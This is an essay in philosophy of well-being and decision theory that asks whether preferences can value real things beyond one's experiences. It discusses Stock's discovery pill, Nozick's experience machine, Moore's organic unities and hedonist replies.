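# Whether a Utility Function Can Value Real Things Beyond One's Own Mental States

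## The question and the terms it needs

Many people want certain things to be real as well as seem real. They want friends who actually like them and discoveries that are true, and they say they would turn down an imitation even if they could never tell the difference. Some philosophers of well-being and decision theorists doubt that this preference makes sense, or that people really have it. Others accept both and ask whether someone who gets a perfect imitation has lost anything.

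Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, describes a conversation that captures the dispute on a small scale. The futurist Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. After the talk, Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun than research that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky replied, "I agree that's possible, so I'll make sure never to take them," and each man was surprised at the other.

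Stock and Yudkowsky agree about what the pill does. Stock treats the extra pleasure as the reason to take it, while Yudkowsky treats the pleasure as a reason to avoid it, presumably because a pill that good would be hard to stop taking. A commenter on the essay doubted that the pill could work, since the mind would look for the accomplishment and find none. That is a fair doubt about pharmacology, but it doesn't affect the choice. Even if the pill also supplied a vivid memory of making the discovery, someone who wanted to make one would still not have done so.

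### Two meanings of "utility"

In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) has a worked example. Your sister has pneumonia, and you can give her penicillin or not. Her living gets utility 1 and her dying gets 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that act:

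EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

This comes to 0.9 for giving the penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it, so you give it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms (among them that she doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), then some utility function exists whose expected value is always higher for the gamble she prefers. The function represents preferences she already has. It follows, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, that one thing has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it, so her preferences maximise utility by definition. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If U represents her preferences over gambles, so does *a*U + *b* for any positive *a*.

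The older meaning is quite different. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in Broome's *Utility* (1991), used the word for the property of an object by which it tends "to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Later writers used it for the happiness itself, and according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, most people until the early twentieth century understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure and absence of pain. Utilitarians today more often use it to mean welfare. The textbook traces the confusion to Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who were drawn both to the idea that only pleasure matters morally and to the idea that only pleasure motivates anyone, which together would leave little need for separate words for what matters and what motivates.

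Whether a utility function can value real things is an open question only if utility represents what someone wants, as it does in decision theory. If utility means pleasure, the answer is no by definition. The same textbook gives the example of a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Perhaps, as some hedonists claim, no human being has ever done this without mistakenly believing it would be better for them, but the definition of utility does not rule such a soldier out. She wants a state of the world in which her comrades live. Even a desire for tea has a state of the world as its object, since a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy it.

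A person's utility can differ from her well-being even if she cares about nothing except her own well-being. Suppose, with Broome, that the goodness of a day for her is the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She may prefer one hour for sure to an even chance of two hours or none. Her utility function can then be, say, the square root of the hours, which gives the sure hour a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.71. Going from one hour to two doubles her good but raises her utility only from 1 to about 1.41. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the general point in 1951, in a passage Broome quotes. One could square all the utilities and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers, so the theorem "has nothing to do with welfare considerations". John Harsanyi disagreed, arguing that the utilities represent how much importance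 a person attaches to her goals. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi, though he adds that Harsanyi had a much better argument available.

A further distinction, between instrumental and terminal value, concerns what the numbers attach to. Penicillin has instrumental value, meaning you want it for what it leads to. If you learned that it would kill your sister, you would fight to keep it away from her. Her life has terminal value, meaning you want it for its own sake. English uses "want" for both, and one thing can have both kinds of value. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache may want relief both for its own sake and to finish an essay. These terms describe much of the disagreement over Stock's pill. If the scientist wants discovery only for the joy it brings, the pill is an easier way to get that joy, but if the scientist also wants discovery for its own sake, the pill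 leaves out part of what the scientist wants.

### Theories of what is good for a person

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good *for* a person, leaving aside whatever merely leads to it. On a mental-state theory, how well a life goes depends only on the experiences in it. Outside events can still affect well-being by causing those experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, mental-state theorists agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life better, and attribute this to the pleasure or other experience it brings.

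Hedonism is the mental-state theory that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. There are other mental-state theories, such as the view that what benefits people is believing that they are getting what they want. Hedonism about value differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that people always act for the sake of what they think will bring them the most pleasure. Someone can believe that only pleasure is good and still accept that people pursue many other things.

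Yudkowsky complained that ethicists often argue as if every desire were ultimately a desire for happiness. Another commenter objected that philosophers mostly argue the opposite. The objection seems right about academic philosophy, since Silverstein concedes in *In Defense of Happiness* that few of his contemporaries defend hedonism.

Preference theory, also called the desire-satisfaction theory, is the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want. On the standard version, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants comes about, whether or not they feel satisfied or even find out. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Derek Parfit's now-standard classification, which lists this theory alongside hedonism and objective list theories. On an objective list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, but pleasure and desire are not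 what make them good.

A nonsentient thing has no experiences, however it behaves. The "zombie" of philosophy of mind is an extreme case, a being physically identical to a human but without experiences. A machine built quite unlike a human body could also be nonsentient, even if it behaved like a loving partner.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a device that replaces all of a person's satisfactions, not just one as Stock's pill does. The passage is four paragraphs long and looks like a digression, but according to *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), it has become perhaps the most widely discussed in the book.

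The user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate it so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside, she doesn't know she is in a tank and thinks everything is really happening. Nozick also rules out two practical reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in as well, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them, and readers are to ignore who would service the machines.

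Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in, and offers three reasons. People want to *do* certain things as well as have the experience of doing them, and in some cases they want the experience only because they first wanted to do the thing. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". He thinks there is no fact about whether a long-term user is brave, kind or witty, and he compares plugging in to a kind of suicide. Finally, the machine confines its user to a man-made reality, without contact with anything deeper than people can construct.

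These reasons don't seem equally strong. People stay kind or witty while they sleep, so Nozick needs a further argument to show that someone floating in a tank has no character. The appeal to a deeper reality will persuade mainly those who think there may be one. The wish to do things is the most widely shared of the three, though Nozick asks why people have it and doesn't answer.

He then tries to repair the machine. A transformation machine would first turn you into the sort of person you would like to be, and he thinks you still wouldn't plug in afterwards. A result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. He suggests that something is still missing because the machine is living your life for you, and people perhaps want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality. The real thing that people want often includes their own part in bringing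 it about. A scientist with a result machine, for example, might have a true theory published and still complain that she hadn't discovered it.

Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). This time the choice is for the rest of one's life, and the user won't remember having made it. He sets aside two related questions, whether you can know that you aren't already plugged in and whether the machine's experiences amount to a real world of their own. He also adds a case without a machine, in which a person is delighted with his life, but his friends only pretend to admire his art, his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few people would want that life for their own children, however good it felt. Nozick writes that connection to what is actual is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important,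 not the reverse.

### Three questions that run together

Someone who refuses the pill or the machine may be answering any of three questions. The coherence question is whether an agent with consistent preferences can value facts outside its own mind. The psychological question is whether people do value such facts for their own sake. The ethical question is whether such facts make a life, or the world, better.

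Answering yes to the question of coherence leaves the other questions open. Imagine an agent that cares only about a certain pebble on the far side of the Moon. An outcome has utility 1 if the pebble lies flat side up and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent believes or feels. The pebble is now flat side down, and the agent has two buttons. The red button turns the pebble over with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent convinced that it has failed. The blue button leaves the pebble alone and makes the agent blissfully certain that it has turned. Pressing red has an expected utility of 0.9 and pressing blue has an expected utility of 0, so the agent presses red. These preferences are odd but consistent. Their consistency doesn't show what human beings care about, and one can accept it without thinking that the agent's life or the universe goes better when the pebble turns over.

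The psychological question doesn't settle the ethical one either. Surveys find that most people refuse the machine, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "most reasonable people value reality" does not entail "reality is valuable", just as the popularity of wealth doesn't show that someone indifferent to money is mistaken. The better argument is an inference to the best explanation, which holds that so many people care about reality for its own sake because it really is good for them. This argument has some force, but only if nothing else better explains why they refuse.

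The ethical question itself divides into what is good and what is good for someone. The serenity of a Vermeer, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Similarly, a world with real discoveries in it might be a better world even if no scientist were better off for their being real. Yudkowsky writes mostly about where he wants to steer the future and how well humanity would have done with it. A mental-state theorist about well-being could accept all of that and still say that the pill would be better *for him*. Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to challenge theories of well-being. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, reports that many of them assume it refutes every theory based only on mental states, but she thinks its implications are less simple.

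### Three views

Yudkowsky and others who hold the hybrid view think that some values require both an experience and its real object. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, explores a version of this view for well-being, on which people are well off when they take pleasure in objective goods that they really possess.

Others think only experiences are good or bad in themselves. On their view, a friend or a discovery matters only because of the experiences it brings to someone, and an imitation that brought everyone the same experiences would be worth just as much.

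Preference theorists think what matters is getting what one wants. On this view, a scientist loses out by taking Stock's pill if she wants to make a real discovery, but not if she only ever wanted the thrill.

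## The view that some values need both an experience and its real object

Yudkowsky defends his refusal of Stock's pill in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He grants that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about things other than happiness. His example is laws against oral sex, where he thinks lawmakers should have let people enjoy what they enjoy. He also grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is therefore their only reason for doing it.

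Any act has several consequences, and the person acting may care about more than one of them. To show that all value reduces to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only consequence people care about for its own sake. Happiness could follow from nearly every decision, and even be what people care about most, without meeting that standard. Yudkowsky took this point from a paper by Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, and he thinks the standard is tough. Concern for other people makes it especially hard to meet. If a father wanted his daughter to be happy only because her happiness gave him a warm glow, he would be just as content with a pill that gave him the glow while she was miserable.

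So far this only removes a bad argument for hedonism. A father who wants his daughter to be happy still wants an experience, hers rather than his own, and someone could care about everybody's happiness and nothing else. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument that experiences aren't enough, which he makes by taking away the parts of a valuable thing one at a time.

Yudkowsky concludes that his moral intuition requires "both the objective and subjective component to grant full value". A screensaver running in a closed room might produce beautiful pictures that nobody ever sees. He would not value it as an end, and he can't think of any lifeless object that he would. It would be like valuing ice cream apart from anyone's eating it. The agent who cares only about a pebble on the Moon is consistent, but its values are nothing like his. Stock's pill also falls short, because it gives the joy of discovery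 without a discovery.

Yudkowsky applies the same test to love. It would disturb him if people retreated into holodecks, the simulated environments of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with "mindless wallpaper", even if they didn't know. He wouldn't go in himself, even if he could take a pill to forget where he was. So his objection can't be that knowing the truth is unpleasant. The real part of a value can also be a history. He cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because someone was manipulating events, even when the resulting state is the same.

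"Full value" suggests that one part without the other still has some value. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim that a future with only one of them would be close to worthless. The essay imagines futures shaped by minds that have almost all human values but lack one. In one example, a mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but has lost the idea that those feelings are about anything. It feels that it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but does neither, "having become its own experience machine". In the converse example, an optimizer without experiences makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to savour them, and Yudkowsky writes that a universe without a witness "might as well not be".

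Both examples have complications. Yudkowsky calls the first mind's future boring and repetitive, since its sense of constant novelty is false, so a reader who recoils from it may be recoiling from the repetition. A mind with a long and varied series of false experiences would be a cleaner test, and I suspect fewer people would call that future worthless. Yudkowsky also admits he doesn't know whether the optimizer is possible. If feeling pleased is just what happens when a system registers progress towards its goals, nothing could make discoveries without enjoying them at least a little.

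### A whole worth more than its parts

A hedonist may think the screensaver example supports hedonism, because if beautiful pictures are worth nothing until someone enjoys them, the enjoyment seems to supply all the value. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes how some hedonists reach their view this way. They ask whether knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty would be good if they brought no enjoyment and the person had no desire for them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the value must lie in the enjoyment. But this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts.

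The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected that assumption in 1903, in *The Ideal*, the final chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. His "principle of organic unities" holds that the value of a whole needn't equal the sum of the values of its parts, or even be proportional to it. He tests for value by isolation, imagining that a thing exists entirely by itself and asking whether its existence would be good. The screensaver in its closed room is nearly a test of this kind. Moore warns that when such a test finds one part of a whole worthless alone, people mistakenly infer that the other part was supplying all the value.

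Moore's example is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. He doubts that feeling the emotion it excites would be worth much without any awareness of the notes or of the relations between them. Hearing every note but noticing none of the melodies or harmonies wouldn't be worth much either. But he counts hearing the music as music and being moved by it among the best things there are. He thinks that the enjoyment of beauty and the affection between people are by far the most valuable things we know.

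Moore realised that all of this could still take place inside a mind, so he asks whether the object has to exist. He compares three people who contemplate equally beautiful qualities with the same appropriate emotion. One looks at a real landscape and believes that it is real. Another imagines a landscape without any belief about whether it exists. The third believes in a landscape that isn't there. Moore thinks that all three have something very good, but he ranks true belief highest, imagination second and false belief lowest.

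Someone might agree with this ranking only because false beliefs lead to disappointment and bad decisions, or because an admirable friend who really exists is good in her own right, whatever anyone believes about her. Moore wants to know whether the reality of the object adds any value beyond these considerations. To exclude disappointment, he imagines a person who has a perfect, eternal illusion of beautiful scenery and admirable companions. He judges a universe containing only this person to be much worse than one in which everything the person believed was true, partly just because the belief is false.

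The word "partly" is hard to establish from this case, because the better universe also contains the admirable companions. Moore tries to address this with a second case, in which a person merely imagines beautiful things that happen to exist. He says this is still worse than believing in them, even though all the objects exist. But believing that you are with a friend is also a different experience from daydreaming about one, and a mental-state theorist can attribute the difference in value to that. Moore's best case is a third, which he mentions only briefly. Suppose that someone loves a person she believes to exist, and there really is a person with exactly the qualities she loves, but it isn't the one she loves. Both people exist and her experience is unchanged. Moore finds this "not so satisfactory" as when the person loved and the person who exists are the same. This case isolates the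 role of the experience's real object, as he intended, but the intuition it relies on is also the weakest of the three.

Moore's claim is about how good a state of affairs is. At the end of the same appendix, Parfit suggests something similar about what is good for a person. Perhaps what is best for people is a composite that includes having knowledge, being engaged in rational activity, experiencing mutual love and being aware of beauty, together with strongly wanting just these things. Either part without the other might have little or no value. Hedonists and objective list theorists would then each have seen half of the truth, since each "put forward as sufficient something that was only necessary". Without endorsing this theory, Parfit offers it as one that might combine what is most plausible in the others, partly because he is struck by how deeply people who have thought about the question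 disagree.

Parfit speaks of pleasure in one sentence and of strongly wanting in the next, so it is unclear which one is the subjective half of the composite. Earlier in the appendix, he mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Freud's last thinking had both halves if the subjective half is wanting, but lacked that half if it is pleasure. I find the wanting version more believable about Freud, but it moves the composite some way towards preference theory, with the restriction that only certain objects count.

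### Enjoying what is good

Later philosophers have built accounts of a good life on this pattern. *Well-being and excellence*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Adams, starts from excellence, the kind of goodness that a sunset, a mathematical proof or an unselfish deed can have. Excellent things are worthy of love or admiration, whether or not they benefit anyone. Adams (2002), in *Précis of finite and infinite goods*, treats a person's well-being as the enjoyment of excellence and identifies the supreme Good with God. Sullivan (2006), in *Review of Finite and Infinite Goods*, calls this account of the good "unfashionably objectivist". Readers who don't believe in God can still accept this view of well-being, but they need another account of what makes a thing excellent.

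Kagan develops in more detail the idea that well-being is enjoying the good. The pleasure has to be taken in the good itself, so it isn't enough for a man to have a loyal friend and be cheerful for an unrelated reason. He has to enjoy the friendship and believe that it is good. How well off he is then depends on how much pleasure he takes in the good, how valuable it is, and how fully he possesses it. Kagan also considers whether well-being on this view requires some virtue.

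Susan Wolf applies the same pattern to meaning. Her view goes back at least to her Princeton lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (Wolf 2007). *Fitting Fulfilment* (2018) gives her slogan that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The object must be worth loving independently of the person who loves it, and it must be what grounds that person's fulfilment. In *Topics for Public Lectures*, Wolf presents meaning as something people want in addition to being happy and good. Someone could therefore accept her account and remain a hedonist about well-being, saying that a life spent on an illusion lacks meaning but is no worse for the person who lives it.

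"Objective" means different things in these theories. When Yudkowsky asks for an objective component, he means a fact outside the mind, such as whether a discovery has been made. Wolf and Adams mean that the thing is truly worth caring about, which a real thing may not be. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. Both the counting and his enjoyment are real, but Wolf would presumably say that he loves the wrong thing. Moore had already distinguished the two failures. He called seeing beautiful qualities in a thing that lacks them an error of judgment, and admiring qualities that aren't beautiful an error of taste, which he thought was usually worse.

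Stock's pill involves only the error of judgment, since nobody doubts that discovery is worth caring about. A hybrid theorist can therefore insist that objects be real without taking a side on whether some pursuits are objectively better than others. Yudkowsky is in this position. In *Value is Fragile* he says that human values are represented only in human brains, and that most possible minds would not share them.

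### The betrayed man and the deceived businessman

More ordinary cases, without pills or machines, also support the theory. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) considers the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying is true, a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him, or when people who are polite to his face despise him, as long as he never feels the effects. It would also be no misfortune for him if, after his death, everyone came to believe that his brother had written his books.

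Nagel offers an argument as well as an appeal to intuition. He thinks it is more natural to say that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Someone who thinks that only felt harms count can say instead that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they learn of it, but this doesn't explain why learning of it should hurt if the betrayal was harmless until then. Nagel adds that a misfortune can consist in a relation between a person and circumstances outside him.

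A hedonist can explain some of the pain of learning of a betrayal, because the man expects worse to come and has to rethink which memories he can enjoy. This doesn't explain all of it, since a dying man with no future to worry about would presumably still be hurt that his friends had never liked him. But the argument doesn't favour the hybrid view over preference theory. If the man simply wanted his friends to like him, learning that they didn't would hurt, and he might not also need to believe that being liked is good.

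Most of the students in one philosophy class disagreed with Nagel, according to Pomona College's *Death Notes for December 1*, which was written for the class. They were inclined to say that if the people you think of as friends unfailingly act as though they like you, that is pretty much the same, for you, as having real friends. One class is a tiny sample, and the students had also been reading Lucretius, who argues against fearing death, but their disagreement is a reason not to treat Nagel's verdict as obvious.

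In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) retells a similar case from Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998). Two businessmen die believing they had everything they wanted, including a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One was right. The other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the business, which would soon be bankrupt. Weijers asks which life you would prefer, or should prefer.

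Since both men are dead, the deceived man will never find out. The comparison also keeps their beliefs the same, which an experience machine needn't do. Most people would choose the undeceived life, but a reader might prefer it partly for the sake of the employees and creditors whom the coming bankruptcy may harm. One can also agree that the deceived man had the worse life but deny that he was worse off, and Kagan himself has argued elsewhere that a person's welfare must consist in facts about that person.

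### What an unreal pleasure is worth

These theories differ on how much an experience is worth when its object is missing. A simple formula makes the differences easier to see. Let E be the strength of an experience, let R be the degree to which its object is real, and let V be the value of having them:

V = *a*E + *b*R + *c*ER

The weight *a* applies to the experience alone, *b* to the real object alone, and *c* to the two combined. Suppose that an ordinary discovery brings joy of strength 1, that R is 1 for a genuine discovery and 0 for a false one, and that *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 7. These invented numbers give four possible cases.

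| | The discovery is real (R = 1) | The discovery is not real (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone feels the joy (E = 1)** | 2 + 1 + 7 = 10 | 2 |
| **Nobody feels the joy (E = 0)** | 1 | 0 |

The joy alone is worth 2 and the discovery alone is worth 1, but together they are worth 10. The extra 7 makes the whole an organic unity in Moore's sense. A hedonist sets *b* and *c* to zero. Yudkowsky's remarks about the screensaver suggest that he sets *b* to zero. Moore gives a beautiful object that no one sees a negligible value, which makes *b* tiny.

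In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker in effect sets *c* to zero. He counts pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as elements of well-being, and argues that each can benefit a person without the others. On his view, a doctor who cures a disease but is too depressed to take any pleasure in it still benefits from the achievement. On the strictest hybrid view she doesn't, which seems harsh. The hybrid theorist can reply that the cure is certainly good for her patients, and that this may be why we think it is good for her too.

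Now let the pill get stronger. A pill of strength E is worth 2E, since R is zero, while the ordinary discovery with its ordinary joy is worth 10. The pill wins as soon as its joy is more than five times as strong. In general it wins when

E > (*a* + *b* + *c*) / *a*

The lower *a* is, the more enjoyable the pill has to be to outweigh the real discovery. With *a* = 0.1 and the other weights unchanged, it has to be more than 81 times as enjoyable. Some amount of enjoyment is always enough unless *a* is zero. In the purely multiplicative version, V = *c*ER, a false discovery is worth nothing however good it feels, because R is zero.

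Yudkowsky told Stock that he would never take the pill, even granting that it would be far more fun. If *a* = 2, his answer should have depended on how much more fun. He could defend his refusal by saying that *a* is zero, as the bleak examples in *Value is Fragile* suggest, or that the value of pleasure by itself levels off. For example, if the first term is *a* × 2E/(1 + E), an ordinary joy still counts for 2, but any pill is worth less than 4. An unreal pleasure then has some value, but never as much as the real discovery, which remains at 10.

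The multiplicative version is simple, but I don't think it can be right about pleasure in general. A hot bath feels good, and the feeling isn't about anything that could turn out to be false. If that pleasure has value, it is hard to see why the pill's pleasure should have none. Suffering is a bigger problem. A man who hallucinates that his daughter has drowned is in agony, even though she is fine. Multiplying his agony by the reality of its object gives zero, but his agony matters, so *a* has to be positive for suffering at least. A hybrid theorist could treat pleasure differently, but would then have to explain why an illusion removes the value of joy but not the badness of grief. It seems better to accept that the pill's pleasure has some value and argue about how much.

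### Which objects count, and how real they must be

With *c* above zero, the value lost when the object is unreal is *b* + *c*E, which grows with the enjoyment. With the same numbers, an ordinary joy loses 8 when its object is unreal, and a joy twice as strong loses 15. A happily deceived man is better off than a gloomily deceived one, but he has also missed more. This fits how people talk about such cases, since they say it is a greater pity to be wrong about a marriage one delighted in than about a lukewarm acquaintance.

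Deception also comes in degrees. Suppose that the businessman's happiness depended equally on his wife, his children, his neighbours and his work, and that only his business partner deceived him. Then R is 0.75 and his life is worth 2 + 0.75 + 5.25 = 8, compared with 10 for a man with no illusions and 2 for one deceived about everything. Each deception lowers the total by 2. Kagan's idea that a person can possess a good more or less fully allows for intermediate cases, but equal steps are only the simplest assumption. A theory that is nearly true keeps most of the value of a discovery. The value of love is harder to predict. The businessman's wife was cheating on him, but she may still have loved him, and it would be odd to score the marriage as zero. If she had only ever pretended to love him, though, the hours when she happened to enjoy his company would restore little of the marriage's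 value.

The formula has no separate term for Moore's daydreamer, who enjoys an object without believing in it. Moore ranked false belief below imagination, so he would need to subtract a penalty for being fooled. If that penalty were 1, a false discovery that the scientist believed in would be worth 1, and an equally enjoyable fantasy of discovery would still be worth 2. On this view, it is better to use a substitute knowingly than to be fooled by an equally enjoyable one. Yudkowsky may not agree, because his worry about the holodeck doesn't depend on whether people know it isn't real.

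Hybrid theorists disagree about which objects belong on the list. Moore put the enjoyment of beauty at the top, while Hooker leaves the appreciation of beauty out. If beauty depends on the beholder, theorists who require objective value have to explain why beauty is an exception. Hauskeller (2016), in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life*, asks whether someone who loves playing the cello loves the cello or their playing of it. It seems to be the playing, and it is strange to describe one's own playing as something outside oneself. This is awkward for Wolf's wording, but the hybrid view can accommodate this because playing the cello, though one's own activity, involves more than one's experience. Someone in a tank could seem to themselves to be playing without actually doing so.

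A more general objection is that a mind may not need to value reality separately, because an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal. Any capable mind would then seek the truth and think about real things, so the mind described in *Value is Fragile*, which only feels that it has made discoveries, would be unlikely to arise.

But usefulness gives a mind reason to be right only about the things that affect its plans. A mind that wants only the feeling of discovery needs to know about its power supply and about anyone who might switch it off. It doesn't need to know whether its discoveries are genuine, because false ones feel the same and are easier to produce. Yudkowsky makes a parallel point about boredom. People want novelty for its own sake, but most possible agents would explore only as long as exploring served their other goals, and would then repeat the best thing they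 had found. Similarly, the mind that wants only the feeling would treat truth as an instrument, like the penicillin, and would stop seeking it wherever a falsehood worked as well.

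## The view that only experiences have value in themselves

Hedonists about well-being think that truth is valuable only as a means for human beings too. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, the philosopher Roger Crisp adds to the definition of hedonism the claim that pleasure is good only because it is pleasant.

This claim matters because someone might agree that pleasure is the only good but think that it is good because people want it. People also want friends and knowledge, so it is hard to see why these wouldn't be good for them too. Crisp (2003) faced this problem in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* because he was then defending preference hedonism. On this view, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants, while having it, because of how it feels. Parfit writes that, on such a view, if you strongly want other people not to deceive you, it is better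 for you to believe that they don't, whether or not this is true.

Crisp's draft answers that something must be both an experience and liked to be good for someone. Citing the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, he argues that this restriction isn't arbitrary, because hedonism starts from the strong intuition that only conscious experience can matter to well-being. But people who reject hedonism reject that intuition. In the published version of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) defends the older view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". This avoids the problem because the goodness then comes from the feeling and not from anyone's wanting it.

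### Knowing that pleasure is good

If pleasure is a feeling, hedonists can say that people know its value by feeling it. Anyone with a bad headache seems to know from the pain alone that something bad is happening. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, imagines a scientist who lists every quality of conscious experience. After listing the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist is left with two qualities that she can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that pleasant feelings are good in themselves by definition, because being good in itself means having the "good" quality.

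No experience shows the value of an unfelt fact in this way. Whether a man's wife is faithful or he wrongly believes she is, he cannot find her faithfulness by examining his experiences. He can only think about faithfulness and judge that it matters. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that such judgments deserve little trust, because people disagree so widely about morality that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. But he thinks people can see the goodness of pleasure by looking inward, much as they can see that lemon yellow is bright. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer cite his argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), where they defend hedonistic utilitarianism.

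Against definitions like Rawlette's, Moore argued that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing, because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the real question is whether a pleasure is good overall. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as an equally pleasant joy in nursing an injured bird, but she still thinks it terrible that anyone enjoys torture, because of what that disposition leads to. She adds that if someone insisted that pleasant feelings were bad in every way, we would suspect them of using "pleasant" for some other feeling.

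This is a good argument that pleasure is good. But hedonists also need to show that nothing else is, and introspection can't show that. A man who attends closely to his joy in his marriage won't discover that his wife's faithfulness has no value apart from that joy. Sinhababu tries to fill this gap by ruling out the other sources of moral knowledge. But he rules them out by reasoning about disagreement, not by introspection, and people who have no trouble feeling pleasure disagree about hedonism too.

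Trusting introspection this much is also in tension with the usual defence of the view that pleasure is a feeling. Critics of that view point out that sunbathing and drinking a cold beer on a hot day don't seem to have any feeling in common. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, answers that people often misjudge their own experience. He quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely looks for anger in himself while washing the dishes, finds none, and is wrong, as his wife can tell from his face. Daniel Haybron describes a whining refrigerator that you stop noticing. You realise that it was spoiling your day and had given you a headache only when the noise stops. All pleasures may likewise share a quality that people fail to notice, but if people can miss something so basic about pleasure, their impressions of its value are also less secure.

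Rawlette gives other evidence for a common quality. Opiates that remove the badness of pain also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. In studies by Michel Cabanac and others, people rated bodily and mental pleasures on a single scale and tended to choose whatever gave the highest total. This makes it more plausible that pleasures are comparable, though it doesn't bear on whether anything besides pleasure is good.

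### The experience requirement

Bramble bases his hedonism on the experience requirement, the claim that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. Otherwise, he thinks, it doesn't "touch" or "get to" her. The requirement excludes the hybrid view as well as preference theory. If well-being consisted in enjoyment together with actual fame, a singer who lost her fame without finding out would be worse off even though her experiences hadn't changed.

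Bramble offers an argument to the many philosophers who don't share this intuition. If something could benefit you without affecting your experiences, it could do so even after your death. But nothing can benefit the dead, so nothing can benefit you without affecting your experiences. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson wanted people to appreciate their work and died knowing that almost nobody did. If posthumous success were good for them, their enormous success would mean that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all, and Bramble thinks it plainly doesn't. He admits that posthumous benefits might exist but always be small, though he can't think why they would be.

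A hybrid theorist can agree about Van Gogh and still reject the requirement. On the strict hybrid view, reality adds value only to an experience that somebody has. Van Gogh despaired of being appreciated, so he had no joy in being appreciated to which his later fame could add value. A deceived husband does have such a joy, but what he is happy about isn't real. His well-being depends on his having the experience, but it can change even if the experience stays the same. A painter who dies happily confident of future fame is a harder case, because the hybrid theorist has to say whether the fame, when it comes, makes that painter's joy more valuable than it would otherwise have been.

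In his 1992 essay *The Limits of Well-Being*, Kagan gives an argument that doesn't depend on death. He treats being well off as a condition of the person, so whatever makes someone better or worse off must make a difference in that person. He suggests that a person simply is a body and a mind. A betrayal that the victim never feels makes no difference in either, so it can't make him worse off.

The journal misprinted Kagan's premise as the claim that a person is just a collection of mental states, and later published an *Erratum*. The misprinted premise would bring hedonists much closer to their conclusion than the one Kagan wrote. His argument allows an undetected, painless tumour to make someone worse off because it changes the person's body, so hedonists still need a reason to deny that such changes can affect well-being in themselves.

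The idea that a harm must change the person harmed is also less obvious than it sounds. A woman whose husband dies abroad becomes a widow at once, before she hears the news and without any change in her body or mind. Kagan has to deny that someone can become badly off in the same way. Nagel would accept it, because he thinks a misfortune can consist in a person's relation to outside circumstances.

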